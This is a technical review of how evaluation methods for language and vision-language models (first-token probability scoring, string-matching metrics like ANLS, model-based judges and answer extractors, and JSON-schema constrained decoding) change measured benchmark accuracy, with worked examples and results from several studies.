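Verma attributes the low score to a mismatch between the chat format and the scored position. The software assumed the option letter would come first, but the chat format didn't reliably put it there. The use of probabilities can't explain the score by itself, because the third set-up also used them and came within 1.4 points of the best result. The score of 21.1% is below the 25% expected from guessing and is almost no evidence of what the model knows.

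The gap between scores from written answers and scores from letter probabilities was 56 points for this model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Verma suggested several possible reasons, including how each model splits option letters into tokens and how its developers trained it, but did not test them. No fixed correction would convert one type of score into the other.

### A benchmark of emotions in faces

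These results are all evidence against first-token scoring. The best multimodal evidence for it comes from a benchmark that VLMs had appeared to fail.

*EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) introduced EmoNet-Face-HQ, a test set of 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts rated each portrait on 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (very strong). Schuhmann and colleagues concluded that, on average, VLMs did not reliably beat random guessing, and trained a specialised model instead.

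They measured agreement with Cohen's weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

O<sub>ij</sub> is the share of images that one rater scores i and the other scores j. E<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the value expected from unrelated ratings. Because the formula squares each difference, a three-level disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-level disagreement.

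Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) found in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* that the benchmark's main prompt asked for a JSON object with exactly 25 emotions but told the model to omit any emotion it would rate 0. A model that saw only three emotions in a face therefore had to invent 22 more. The benchmark's software rejected replies with any other number of emotions and asked again, up to 20 times.

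The benchmark's data show how much the prompt could matter. Under this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash named 25 emotions for every face, and its kappa was −0.001. Under a second prompt with no fixed number, it named about five, and its kappa was 0.432. Both scores came from written text, so they are evidence about the prompt, not about probabilities. The second prompt also included worked examples and a different output format, which may have contributed to the improvement.

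The fixed number of emotions doesn't explain every result. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.527 under the first prompt, largely because it didn't follow the instruction to give 25 emotions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.000 under the second prompt.

### Reading the same faces from probabilities

Hallmen and colleagues then tested eleven open-weight VLMs with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the images, expert ratings and metric, but asked "Does this face express X?" for each of the 40 emotions instead of requesting one list, and recorded P(yes). For comparison, they scored each model's written JSON ratings, using whichever of two prompts suited the model better. One prompt had no fixed number of emotions.

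The main results cover the five emotions on which the experts agreed most: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude.

| Ratings compared with an individual expert | Mean weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Eleven VLMs, parsed JSON | 0.425 |
| Another expert | 0.468 |
| Eleven VLMs, P(yes) | 0.553 |
| Smaller version of the benchmark's specialised model | 0.555 |
| Average of three other experts | 0.563 |

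With P(yes), all eleven models agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did. Only one was significantly better than the average of three experts, which is a harder standard. Across all 40 emotions, all eleven models were again significantly above the level of agreement between experts, which was only 0.202.

P(yes) lies between 0 and 1, so Hallmen and colleagues converted it to the 0–7 scale. For each emotion, they ranked the images by P(yes) and assigned ratings in the same proportions as the experts used. They fitted this conversion on half of the images and applied it to the other half. They treated the written ratings the same way.

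One portrait shows why it helps to convert P(yes) to ranks. Three of the four experts saw some elation in it, but Gemma-4-12B left elation out of its written list. The model's P(yes) for elation was only 0.011, but that was higher than for 84% of the images. The model tended to give "yes" a low probability, and ranking corrected for this.

The result depends heavily on this calibration step. When the researchers instead multiplied P(yes) by seven and rounded, the mean fell to 0.415. The written ratings scored 0.394 without conversion, so the probabilities' advantage shrank from 0.128 to 0.021. This is a harsh test because raw probabilities are a poor measure of intensity, but someone without expert-rated images for calibration shouldn't expect a score near 0.553.

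### What produced the gain?

Hallmen and colleagues asked about one emotion at a time and read a probability instead of text. To separate the effects of these two changes, they also asked for a single digit from 0 to 7 for each emotion on 500 of the images. The first figure below is derived from the gains they report.

| Question | Reading | Mean weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One list covering all emotions | Written ratings | about 0.413 |
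| One digit per emotion | The digit the model would print | 0.472 |
| One digit per emotion | Average of the digits, weighted by probability | 0.521 |
| One yes/no question per emotion | P(yes) | 0.527 |

About half of the gain came from the question format. Asking for one printed digit at a time was enough to raise the average above 0.454, the level of agreement among experts on these images. This method works without access to probabilities, but it takes 40 questions per face.

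The other half came from reading probabilities. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the digit 2 and 0.4 to the digit 5, it prints 2, but the weighted average is 3.2, which also reflects the probability of 5. Asking for a digit or for yes/no made no significant difference.

When the researchers reduced P(yes) to a plain yes or no by cutting it at 0.5, kappa fell to 0.362, below the score for the original lists, because two levels can't express intensity. They also matched P(yes) to the coarse levels of each model's written ratings, keeping only its ordering of the images. This scored 0.478, so about 40% of the gain came from better ordering and the rest from finer distinctions.

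Several other explanations do not account for the gain. Averaging 16 written replies per image scored 0.424, no better than the original written ratings. The gain was similar with the benchmark's retries included (0.124) and when both methods used only images with readable replies (0.129). Across three wordings of the yes/no question, all 33 combinations of model and wording scored above the agreement between experts.

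### The answer-mass check

All the main P(yes) results used the prefix "Answer:". Without it, three reasoning models would have started with their reasoning. The "yes" and "no" tokens had a combined probability of at most 0.00000026 without the prefix, but P(yes) would still have had a value for every face.

Hallmen and colleagues report the answer mass, which is the share of first-token probability that falls on any form of "yes" or "no". It is the denominator of the P(yes) formula. In the runs they report, each model's average was between 0.798 and 1.000. Frontera Del Valle uses a similar check and does not score a model when the candidate answers receive less than half of the probability.

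A high answer mass doesn't guarantee a good measurement. Gemma-3-4b had an answer mass of 0.965 without the prefix, but its kappa was below the agreement between experts, and adding the prefix raised it by 0.139. None of the other seven models that could be scored without a prefix gained more than 0.009.

The check also can't show what the model would have done without the prefix. A model that would have refused to judge someone's face may give nearly all of its probability to "yes" and "no" once the evaluator has written "Answer:" for it.

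### Real photographs

The gain was much smaller on real faces. Hallmen and colleagues used FACES, a set of 2,052 photographs, each showing one of 171 people posing one of six expressions. The model named one expression in the text method, while the software chose the expression with the highest P(yes) in the probability method.

Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points. Six models improved significantly, three showed no clear change and two got worse, including Gemma-3-12b, which lost 6.3 points. When the researchers removed the neutral expression and left out a model whose truncated replies were distorting its text score, accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points.

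FACES differs from the first benchmark in its scoring as well as its images. Each photograph has one correct label, so the scoring ignores the finer distinctions that produced much of the earlier gain. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether probabilities would help with graded ratings of real faces.

### When the probability is the better instrument

The 2024 papers and the EmoNet-Face-HQ results are compatible because they concern different uses of the first token's probability. The 2024 papers used it to predict which option a chat model would write, while Hallmen and colleagues used it to recover a graded judgement that the written reply had reduced to a few levels.

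For a single choice, the two methods should nearly always agree if the model starts directly with its answer, because greedy decoding writes the most probable token and first-token scoring selects the same one. Frontera Del Valle found agreement on 97–100% of trials where both methods worked. Jayakumar and Thilak found identical F1 scores, to four decimal places, on four of five VLMs. On the fifth, InstructBLIP, the text parser caused the difference by effectively recording "yes" every time, while the probabilities gave F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.88.

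First-token probabilities are most useful when the evaluator needs a ranking or a degree of confidence. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark on retinal images, takes the yes/no label from the written reply and uses the first-token probability to test how well a model ranks images and how reliable its confidence is.

If the model would have started with a refusal, a preamble or its reasoning, the probability of the first answer token describes a hypothetical answer. It may still be informative, as Llama-3.1-8B's 63.1% on MMLU showed, but it doesn't describe what a user would see. Refusal rates have to be measured from written replies.

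A model's internal state can contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied emotion recognition from recorded speech. The models' written answers were right 47.4% of the time on average, while a simple classifier trained on their internal state was right 75.2% of the time. Changing the parts of that state outside the answer scores usually had little effect on the written answers. A high classifier score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

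The right method therefore depends on what the score is for. A developer should test P(yes) if software will use it to rank photographs, but should test the replies if users will read them. Comparing open-weight and commercial models can be harder, because Frontera Del Valle found no usable first-token probabilities in the interfaces for Gemini and GPT-4o and had to score both from text.

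## Can a second model recover correct answers that string rules reject?

One benchmark marked the answer "Air France" wrong because its reference was "Airfrance". The scoring program extracted the answer correctly but failed to match it to the reference, so a better extraction rule wouldn't have helped. A language model used for scoring would probably accept the answer, but it might also accept wrong answers or supply answers that the first model never gave.

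### Three comparison rules

Under exact match, the airline answer scores 0 even after lower-casing, because "air france" and "airfrance" still differ by a space.

ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity) gives partial credit for near matches. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other. If that count is d and the longer string has L characters, the score is

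$$s = \begin{cases} 1 - d/L & \text{if } d/L < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The airline names are one edit apart and the longer one has 10 characters, so the answer scores 0.9. "The sign says STOP" is 14 edits from "STOP" and has 18 characters, so d/L is 0.78 and the score is 0. ANLS therefore gives partial credit for a small spelling error but none for a short answer placed in a full sentence. It also gives credit for some wrong answers, such as "C-6" when the right room is "C-5", which scores 0.67.

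ChartQA's 5% numeric tolerance suits values read from a chart's axis but not years. If the reference is 2014, an answer of 1920 is 4.7% off, so a program that applied the rule to years would accept it.

### How many official errors were acceptable answers?

Ye and colleagues tested four open-weight and two commercial VLMs on six benchmarks and collected more than 37,000 answers that the benchmarks' own metrics had marked wrong. They gave each answer to a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, along with the question and the reference answers but not the image, and asked it whether the answer meant the same as a reference.

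The table shows the range across the four open-weight models. DocVQA and InfographicVQA use ANLS, and ChartQA uses the 5% tolerance.

| Benchmark | Official errors judged acceptable | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photographs) | 28.5–47.7% | 7.5–10.8 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 21.2–32.2% | 3.4–6.1 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 18.9–46.1% | 1.4–2.9 |
| InfographicVQA | 7.2–9.2% | 1.8–3.7 |
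| ChartQA, human-written part | 6.6–14.1% | 2.2–3.0 |
| ChartQA, machine-generated part | 0.0–4.1% | 0.0–0.5 |

The judge raises measured accuracy by the official error rate multiplied by the share of those errors it accepts as correct. Official scoring marked 15.7% of InternVL3-8B's ST-VQA answers wrong, and the judge accepted 47.7% of those, which adds 7.5 points. Accepting a high share of errors adds little when a model makes few of them. The judge accepted 77.8% of GPT-5.4's errors on DocVQA, but that was only 7 of 9 errors in a sample of 200 questions.

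Human reviewers checked 570 of the judge's decisions. They agreed with 97.6% of its acceptances (precision), and the judge had accepted 95.5% of the answers they considered acceptable (recall). If the sample is representative, the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel out, and the true number of acceptable answers is about 2% higher than its count.

The audit checked only answers that the official metrics had marked wrong, so it could raise scores but not lower them. For example, a wrong number within the 5% tolerance still counts as correct. The corrected scores are good evidence that the official metrics are too strict, but they are biased estimates of accuracy.

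### Which answers the metrics reject

Ye and colleagues sorted most questions into four answer types. The examples show typical answers in a form that the benchmark did not expect.

| Answer type | Reference | Model's answer | Official errors judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, date or yes/no | 2014 | A sentence giving the year and a percentage | 21.1% |
| Text read from the image | SEPTRA | SEPTRA Suspension | 36.4% |
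| Code or identifier | C-5 | The women's gym is located in C-5. | 21.4% |
| List or several parts | Austria, Chile | Austria and Chile | 39.2% |

This helps explain the low figures for ChartQA's machine-generated part, where 86% of the answers are of the first type. But in the paper's own comparison, the benchmark explained more of the variation in which errors the judge accepted (5.0%) than the answer type did (2.4%). Also, nearly half of ST-VQA's questions fit none of the four types.

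The wording of the prompt can matter far more than either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.2% on TextVQA when the prompt ended with "Give only the final short answer", but 25.8% when it said "Provide a brief, exact answer". A user would hardly notice the difference between these instructions. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to wordy replies, which the string comparison marked wrong.

### Rankings and repairs without a model

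The judge's corrections barely changed the order of the four open-weight models. InternVL3 overtook Llama-3.2 on TextVQA by 0.1 points, and Llama-3.2 overtook InternVL3 on DocVQA by 0.2 points, margins of only a few questions.

The gaps between models changed more. On ST-VQA, Gemma3's lead over Llama-3.2 grew from 1.4 to 3.7 points, while InternVL3's lead over Qwen2.5-VL shrank from 8.5 to 6.2. The official scores are mostly adequate for identifying the best model, but they could mislead a reader about the size of its lead.

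Fixed rules can recover some of the rejected answers without a second model. Ye and colleagues tried cleaning the model's answers, for example by trimming "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m." to the date in the reference answer. They also tried accepting more forms of each reference answer.

| Repair | Gain in accuracy, in points | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the model's answer | 0.26 | 31 |
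| Accept more forms of the reference | 1.06 | 0 |
| Both | 1.34 | 4 |

Together, the repairs recovered a net 2,237 of the 166,731 answers in about 45 seconds on an 80-core machine. They fixed 17% of the answers that had been marked wrong but that the judge considered acceptable. Recognizing the rest mostly required knowledge of aliases or paraphrases. The combined repair added 2.14 points on ChartQA's human-written part, where the judge's correction averaged 2.8 points, but only 1.71 on ST-VQA, where the judge's correction averaged 9.2.

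Most of the gain came from the references rather than the answers, so a benchmark's maintainers could fix much of the problem once, for every model, by publishing longer lists of accepted answers.

### Extracting an answer and judging it

Evaluators use a second model as an extractor or a judge. An extractor reads a reply and reports which answer the first model gave, which it can do without the reference answer. A judge compares the reply with the reference and decides whether the reply is correct. Scoring "Air France" requires a judge, but an extractor is enough for the long café reply that ends "so the answer is B".

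Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-Bench*, describe a model used purely as an extractor. Their benchmark has 1,500 questions, nearly all multiple choice, and tests whether VLMs answer equally well when the question itself appears as an image. They found exact string matching unreliable for wordy replies, so a GPT model reads each reply and reports the final answer under these rules:

1. It uses only the reply and the list of options.
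2. It maps the option that the model finally chose to a letter, even if the model described the option in words.
3. It must not solve the question again, correct the model's reasoning or infer a missing answer.
4. If the reply is a refusal or an error message, or has no identifiable final answer, it is invalid and counts as wrong.

For the five café replies, these rules give B, B, C and two invalid replies, as a careful reader would. The option-letter parsers described earlier both returned a letter for the truncated reply. However, the third rule is only an instruction, which the model may not follow. Liu and colleagues don't name the GPT version they used or report how often its extractions matched those of human readers.

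### How extractors compare with human readers

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for text-only models. Eight language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. Four people then read 1,000 replies and recorded the answer each one gave, or marked it as having no valid answer.

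The researchers compared these readings with text rules and xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Prompt | Text rules | xFinder (8B) | Human readers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No format request | 0.907 | 0.958 | 0.982 |
| Reason first | 0.843 | 0.897 | 0.970 |
| Fixed answer format | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
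| Five worked examples | 0.973 | 0.973 | 1.000 |

With a fixed format or worked examples, text rules were nearly as good as the trained extractor. The extractor helped most when models wrote freely, but it also disagreed most with people on those replies. A version with 0.5 billion parameters did almost as well as the larger one (average kappa 0.952 versus 0.953).

The choice of extractor changed how much reasoning appeared to help. With text rules, the eight models averaged 57.6% when they reasoned first and 57.7% when they used a fixed format. With xFinder, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%, a gain of 2.3 points from reasoning. The text rules had found no answer in 8.2% of the replies with reasoning.

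These results support using a trained extractor for long replies, but the 2.3 points may be slightly too high because some of the recovered answers may not have been in the replies.

### When the extractor answers the question itself

xFinder and the human readers disagreed mostly on replies that the readers had marked as having no valid answer. For example, xFinder picked a letter for a reply in which the model being tested reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then ended with "Answer: B. Africa". It also picked one for a reply that declared each of the four options correct in turn.

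Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 test replies of each kind. The larger xFinder model flagged 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of those with several answers as invalid. The figure for contradictory replies is low partly because of a disputable convention that they should all count as invalid. An evaluator could reasonably accept a model's last stated answer, which would make "B" the right extraction. That reasoning does not justify choosing one letter when a reply endorses all four.

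They also tested whether xFinder would solve the question itself when a reply didn't single out any answer. They wrote three kinds of these ambiguous replies, and the table shows the results for two of them on MMLU-Redux. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Extractor and reply type | Given a letter | Letters that were right | Empty replies scored as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
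| xFinder (8B), type A | 58.9% | 68.2% | 40.2% |
| xFinder (8B), type C | 15.3% | 74.8% | 11.4% |
| xFinder (0.5B), type A | 45.7% | 29.3% | 13.4% |
| xFinder (0.5B), type C | 96.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |

The larger extractor's letters were correct far more often than the 25% expected by chance, so it was using its own knowledge of the subject. The smaller extractor's accuracy was close to chance. A more capable extractor can therefore inflate measured accuracy more, because it more often turns a missing answer into a correct one.

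Molfese and colleagues wrote these replies to provoke the fault, so the rates in an ordinary evaluation should be much lower. The risk may also be smaller for questions about images. An extractor that can't see the café chart can't work out that tea sold the most, although it could guess. It could still work out answers to questions that don't depend on the image, and a third of VISTA-Bench's questions have no accompanying picture.

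An evaluator can easily test whether the second model invents answers by mixing in replies that contain no answer and counting how many it assigns a letter.

### Most of the errors come after parsing

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) measured how often a text rule fails across 36 open-weight models and 15 text-only benchmarks. The prompt asked each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. The table shows, for five of the models, the share of replies in which the rule found no answer.

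| Model | MMLU (multiple choice) | SQuAD-v2 (reading) | GSM8K (maths) | MATH (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 94.1% | 38.6% | 6.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9% | 0.3% | 25.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 6.3% |

Larger models usually followed the format more often, but Llama-3 70B was an exception. Parsing failures alone lowered its accuracy on MATH by 71.5 points, so most of the replies that the rule rejected were right. Some failures were not formatting faults, though, because a long solution could reach the 2,048-token reply limit before the final line.

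A high parse rate did not guarantee an accurate score. On the four reading benchmarks, the rule found an answer in nearly all of Gemma-3 27B's replies, but the model's measured accuracy was still 28.7 points too low. On multiple choice, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points, and parsing failures caused only 0.5 points of that loss. Its rank among the 36 models fell by an average of almost 18 places.

These losses happened when the program compared the extracted text with the reference. In one MATH reply, the model gave the right answer, 45, but wrapped it in typesetting commands, and the comparison rejected it. The extraction pattern keeps everything after "Final answer:", so a letter followed by the option's wording would also fail an exact match. Better normalisation could probably prevent much of this loss, so the text rule is a rather weak baseline.

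### A small trained judge

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then trained a judge with only 210 million parameters. It takes the question, the reference and the reply, and returns the probability that the reply is correct as a number, so there is no written verdict to parse. They trained it on about a million examples labelled by a much larger language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. Human reviewers agreed with 97.5% of the labels in a sample of 3,212.

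The researchers compared three ways of marking replies as right or wrong, using the large model's labels as the standard:

| Task | Text rule | Text rule, with the judge when parsing fails | Judge on every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Reading | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Maths | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

Using a model only as a fallback is common and saves computing, but the middle column shows that it recovers less than half of the available improvement on maths and under a fifth on the other tasks. The fallback is never run on replies that the rule parsed but then compared wrongly.

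The small judge roughly matched general-purpose models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on most tasks, and beat both by 8.2 points on SQuAD-v2. Part of that lead may come from training the judge on labels from the same model that produced the reference labels. But human reviewers disagreed with only 2.9% of the SQuAD-v2 labels they checked, which is too few to explain the whole lead.

A poorly chosen judge model can be less accurate than a text rule. On MMLU, the text rule graded 88.1% of replies correctly. The largest version of JudgeLM, a family of models built for judging, graded 66.6% correctly, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 that was not trained as a judge graded 50.2% correctly, about the same as random guessing. Letting the general-purpose judges reason before giving a verdict didn't improve their accuracy.

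### Judges that can't see the image

Ye and colleagues' judge received only text, so it could check an answer against the reference but not against the picture. Suppose a street photograph shows a "STOP" sign and a "ONE WAY" sign, the question asks what the sign says, and the reference is "STOP". A text-only judge would reject "ONE WAY", even though that is what one of the signs says. The judge can also accept a plausible synonym that the image rules out, such as "coach" for a picture of a city bus.

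Comparing the judge's decisions with those of human reviewers reveals these mistakes only if the reviewers look at the images. Ye and colleagues don't state whether theirs did. They treat the judge as a test of an answer's wording, not as evidence that the model understood the image.

The small trained judge has the same limit. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that a version trained without the question could score multimodal tasks whose answers are text, but they tested it only on text tasks. Leaving out the question lowered accuracy by 5 points on reading tasks and by almost nothing on multiple choice or maths.

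A judge that is shown the image can misread it. Liu and colleagues used a VLM with 32 billion parameters to check whether their software had drawn each question correctly as an image. Its ratings matched human ratings on 75% of 200 test images, and most of its errors were overly strict ratings. For one image in small type, it reported that words were missing when they were there. Rating the quality of an image is a different task from judging an answer, so this figure doesn't transfer directly, but it suggests that evaluators should check an image-reading judge against people before trusting it. They should also compare it with a text-only judge on the same answers, which none of these papers did.

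### Disagreement, cost and updates

Ye and colleagues repeated their whole audit with a second text-only judge, moonshot-v1-8k. The two judges accepted similar shares of the errors, 31.5% and 33.7%, and their shares for each benchmark correlated at 0.999. But they disagreed on 10.5% of individual answers, about 3,900 in total. The overall shares were close because the disagreements ran in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

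A judge is therefore more reliable for estimating how many correct answers a benchmark misses than for deciding whether a particular answer is right. It also can't settle very close rankings. The audit's two ranking changes rested on margins of 0.1 and 0.2 points, which a different judge could easily reverse.

Time and expense are smaller obstacles than they used to be. The small judge takes about 0.2 seconds per reply on a laptop processor, so it would need around nine hours to judge all 166,731 answers from the open-weight models in the audit, or two hours for only the official errors. A large hosted model costs more, but an evaluator can reduce the bill by applying fixed repairs first and sending the model only the answers that still don't match.

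The provider of a hosted judge can also replace the model behind the same name without the evaluator's knowledge. None of these papers measured the effect of such an update, but the two judges in the audit give a rough idea of its possible size. Switching from one to the other would raise the average accuracy of the open-weight models by about half a point (2.2% of the errors, which are 22% of the answers). That would hardly matter if the evaluator scored every model with the same judge. But if the evaluator scored a new model with the updated judge and kept the older models' previous scores, the half-point difference would exceed the 0.3-point gap between the closest models on TextVQA.

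An open-weight judge avoids this because the evaluator can keep an exact copy. With a hosted judge, the evaluator can save every raw reply and rescore all the models after an update. Testing both versions of the judge on a fixed set of human-labelled replies would then show whether the new one is more accurate.

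## How does a JSON schema restrict what a model can answer?

A JSON schema can restrict a reply while the model is writing it, whereas extraction rules and judges work on replies that already exist. With constrained decoding, every finished reply has its answer in a known field, so the evaluator doesn't have to search for it. But the software does this by blocking some of the model's possible replies, so the recorded answer may differ from the one the model would have given in free text.

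### From schema to allowed tokens

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the algorithm. Software known as an engine first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable string. It then repeats these steps:

1. The engine works out where the text so far stands in the grammar.
2. It lists the tokens that could come next without breaking the grammar.
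3. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. It chooses a token, by greedy decoding or sampling, and adds it to the text.

The loop ends when the software chooses the end marker, which stays blocked until the object is complete. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v at step t, and V<sub>t</sub> is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

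$$q_t(v) = \begin{cases} p_t(v)/Z_t & \text{if } v \in V_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z_t = \sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)$$

Z<sub>t</sub> is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. For the café schema, with its "reasoning" and "answer" fields, the restrictions vary greatly from one position to the next (leaving aside optional spaces):

| Text so far | What can come next |
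|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` |
| `{` | `"reasoning"` |
| `{"reasoning": "The bar for tea` | Almost any text, or a closing quotation mark |
| `{"reasoning": "The bar for tea is tallest.", "answer": "` | A, B, C or D |
| `{"reasoning": "The bar for tea is tallest.", "answer": "B` | A closing quotation mark |

A single token can span more than one part of a grammar. For example, a vocabulary may contain one token for a quotation mark followed by a curly bracket, which closes both the string and the object. An engine therefore has to check every character in a token, and *GrammarRL* (2026) describes one that looks ahead to do this.

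Constrained decoding does not require retraining the model. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that it works with any decoding method but needs the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, which commercial interfaces did not provide at the time. Providers now run constrained decoding on their own servers, as Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation explains.

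Masking tokens doesn't tell the model what format to use. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) left out constrained decoding with no format information in the prompt because it produced incoherent text. Most evaluations with constrained decoding therefore also include a format request, and the request and the constraint can affect the score separately.

### Three meanings of "structured output"

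People use the term "structured output" for methods that offer quite different guarantees:

| Method | What it guarantees | A reply it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Format request | Nothing | `Tea, I think.` |
| JSON mode | Valid JSON with any content | `{"drink": "probably tea"}` |
| Schema with an enum | The named fields, with a listed value in the enum field | `{"answer": "B"}` |

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* documentation recommends using a schema instead of JSON mode where possible. It also warns that in JSON mode, a model that hasn't been told to write JSON may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit. An evaluator would then see a truncated reply with no answer, even though the model might have answered easily in free text.

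A schema can fix the fields without limiting their values. If "answer" accepts any string, then `{"answer": "The tallest bar is tea"}` is valid, and the evaluator still has to match that sentence to an option. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of schema a format constraint. It uses "validity constraint" for a schema that also limits the values, for example to whole numbers from 0 to 999 in a maths contest where every answer lies in that range.

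### What an enum does to one answer

Suppose the café question has only two options, A for coffee and B for tea. The model's first token is "The" with probability 0.60, "A" with probability 0.25 and "B" with probability 0.15. If the model starts with a letter, that letter is the whole reply. If it starts with "The", it writes a sentence comparing the bars, then concludes B nine times in ten and A otherwise.

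In free text, the probability of B is

$$0.15 + 0.60 \times 0.90 = 0.69$$

An enum that accepts only A and B blocks "The". The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.40, so the probability of B becomes

$$\frac{0.15}{0.40} = 0.375$$

Given the same image, the model now chooses the right answer, B, 37.5% of the time instead of 69%. Most of B's probability came from replies that began with a sentence. The mask removes those replies and keeps only the ratio between the two immediate answers, which favours A. With greedy decoding, the model would answer A every time under the enum.

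When each option letter is a single token, greedy decoding with an enum is the same calculation as first-token scoring, because both pick the most probable option letter at a fixed position. It therefore has the same weaknesses, but they are harder to notice because the letter appears in an ordinary-looking reply.

The example leaves out the JSON around the answer. In practice, the model chooses an enum value right after the text `"answer": "`, which works like the answer prefixes described earlier, so the mask might remove very little probability. But the model would still have to answer without first writing the sentence that usually led it to B.

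The lower Z is, the more the mask changes the model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the masked distribution is from the original, is −ln Z at each step. It is 0.92 when Z is 0.40 and 0.01 when Z is 0.99. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) finds that the distortion is small when the model already favours valid tokens. At the answer position, Z is essentially the answer mass from the section on first-token scoring, so an evaluator with an open-weight model can record it and treat a low value as a warning sign.

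### Reasoning before or after the answer

Models write from left to right, so each field can depend only on the fields before it. If "reasoning" comes first, the model can write the sentence beginning with "The" there before it chooses a letter. If every reply included reasoning like that, the model would choose B 90% of the time. If "answer" comes first, the model chooses the letter before writing any reasoning, and the "reasoning" field can only justify that choice. With the numbers above, it would still choose B 37.5% of the time. A reader who saw only the extracted letters couldn't tell which order the evaluator had used.

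OpenAI states that its models produce fields in the order the schema lists them. According to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, the same is true of Gemini 2.5 and later models. The order is easy to change by accident because JSON treats objects with the same fields in a different order as equivalent. A program that sorts fields alphabetically would put "answer" before "reasoning" without causing an error.

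Field order should matter less if the model reasons before it starts the object, as some models do in a hidden reasoning trace. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method in which the model reasons in free text and the mask applies only to the final JSON object.

### When masking cannot lower accuracy

In the example, masking reduced the probability of the right answer from 69% to 37.5%, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower expected accuracy. The two results are compatible because they are based on different definitions of a correct reply.

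The proof keeps the prompt, the expected output format and any reasoning before the answer fixed. Let y* be the correct answer, written as one exact sequence of T tokens, and let P(y*) be its probability without the mask. Masking divides the probability of each token in that sequence by Z at that step, so

$$P_{\text{masked}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(y^*)$$

Each Z is a sum of probabilities and can't exceed 1, and dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't make a probability smaller. The proof needs two conditions:

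- The correct answer must satisfy the schema.
- At every step, at least one allowed token must have a probability above zero.

Accuracy rises if the mask removes any token with a positive probability on the way to y*. Otherwise it stays the same.

The definition of accuracy matters as much as these conditions. A reply counts as correct only if it is y* itself, so a right answer in a form that the evaluation can't extract counts as wrong. Applied to the café example, that definition gives a different result from a more lenient one:

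| What counts as correct | Free text | Enum |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bare letter B | 15% | 37.5% |
| Any reply that concludes B | 69% | 37.5% |

The theorem covers the first row. In the second row, 54 of the 69 percentage points come from sentences that the enum blocks but an extractor could have parsed. Some correct replies therefore break the schema, so the first condition fails.

The argument still holds if several forms of the answer count as correct, provided the schema allows all of them. It also holds for greedy decoding, because the mask changes nothing when the most probable token at every step is already allowed. A correct reply that fits the schema therefore stays correct.

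Models often break the first condition by wrapping JSON in a Markdown code fence, the row of backticks that marks a block of code. Nguyen and colleagues count these replies as failures, though they acknowledge that this may seem harsh. They point out that an evaluator who wants to accept the fence must also allow it in the schema, or the guarantee no longer holds.

Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000" and the reference answer is "89000". An engine that allows only digits blocks the comma, and the model may then write "890000" instead. Under exact match, blocking the comma doesn't change the score, because "89,000" would also have been marked wrong. But many evaluators remove commas before comparing numbers, so they would have accepted "89,000" and will reject "890000".

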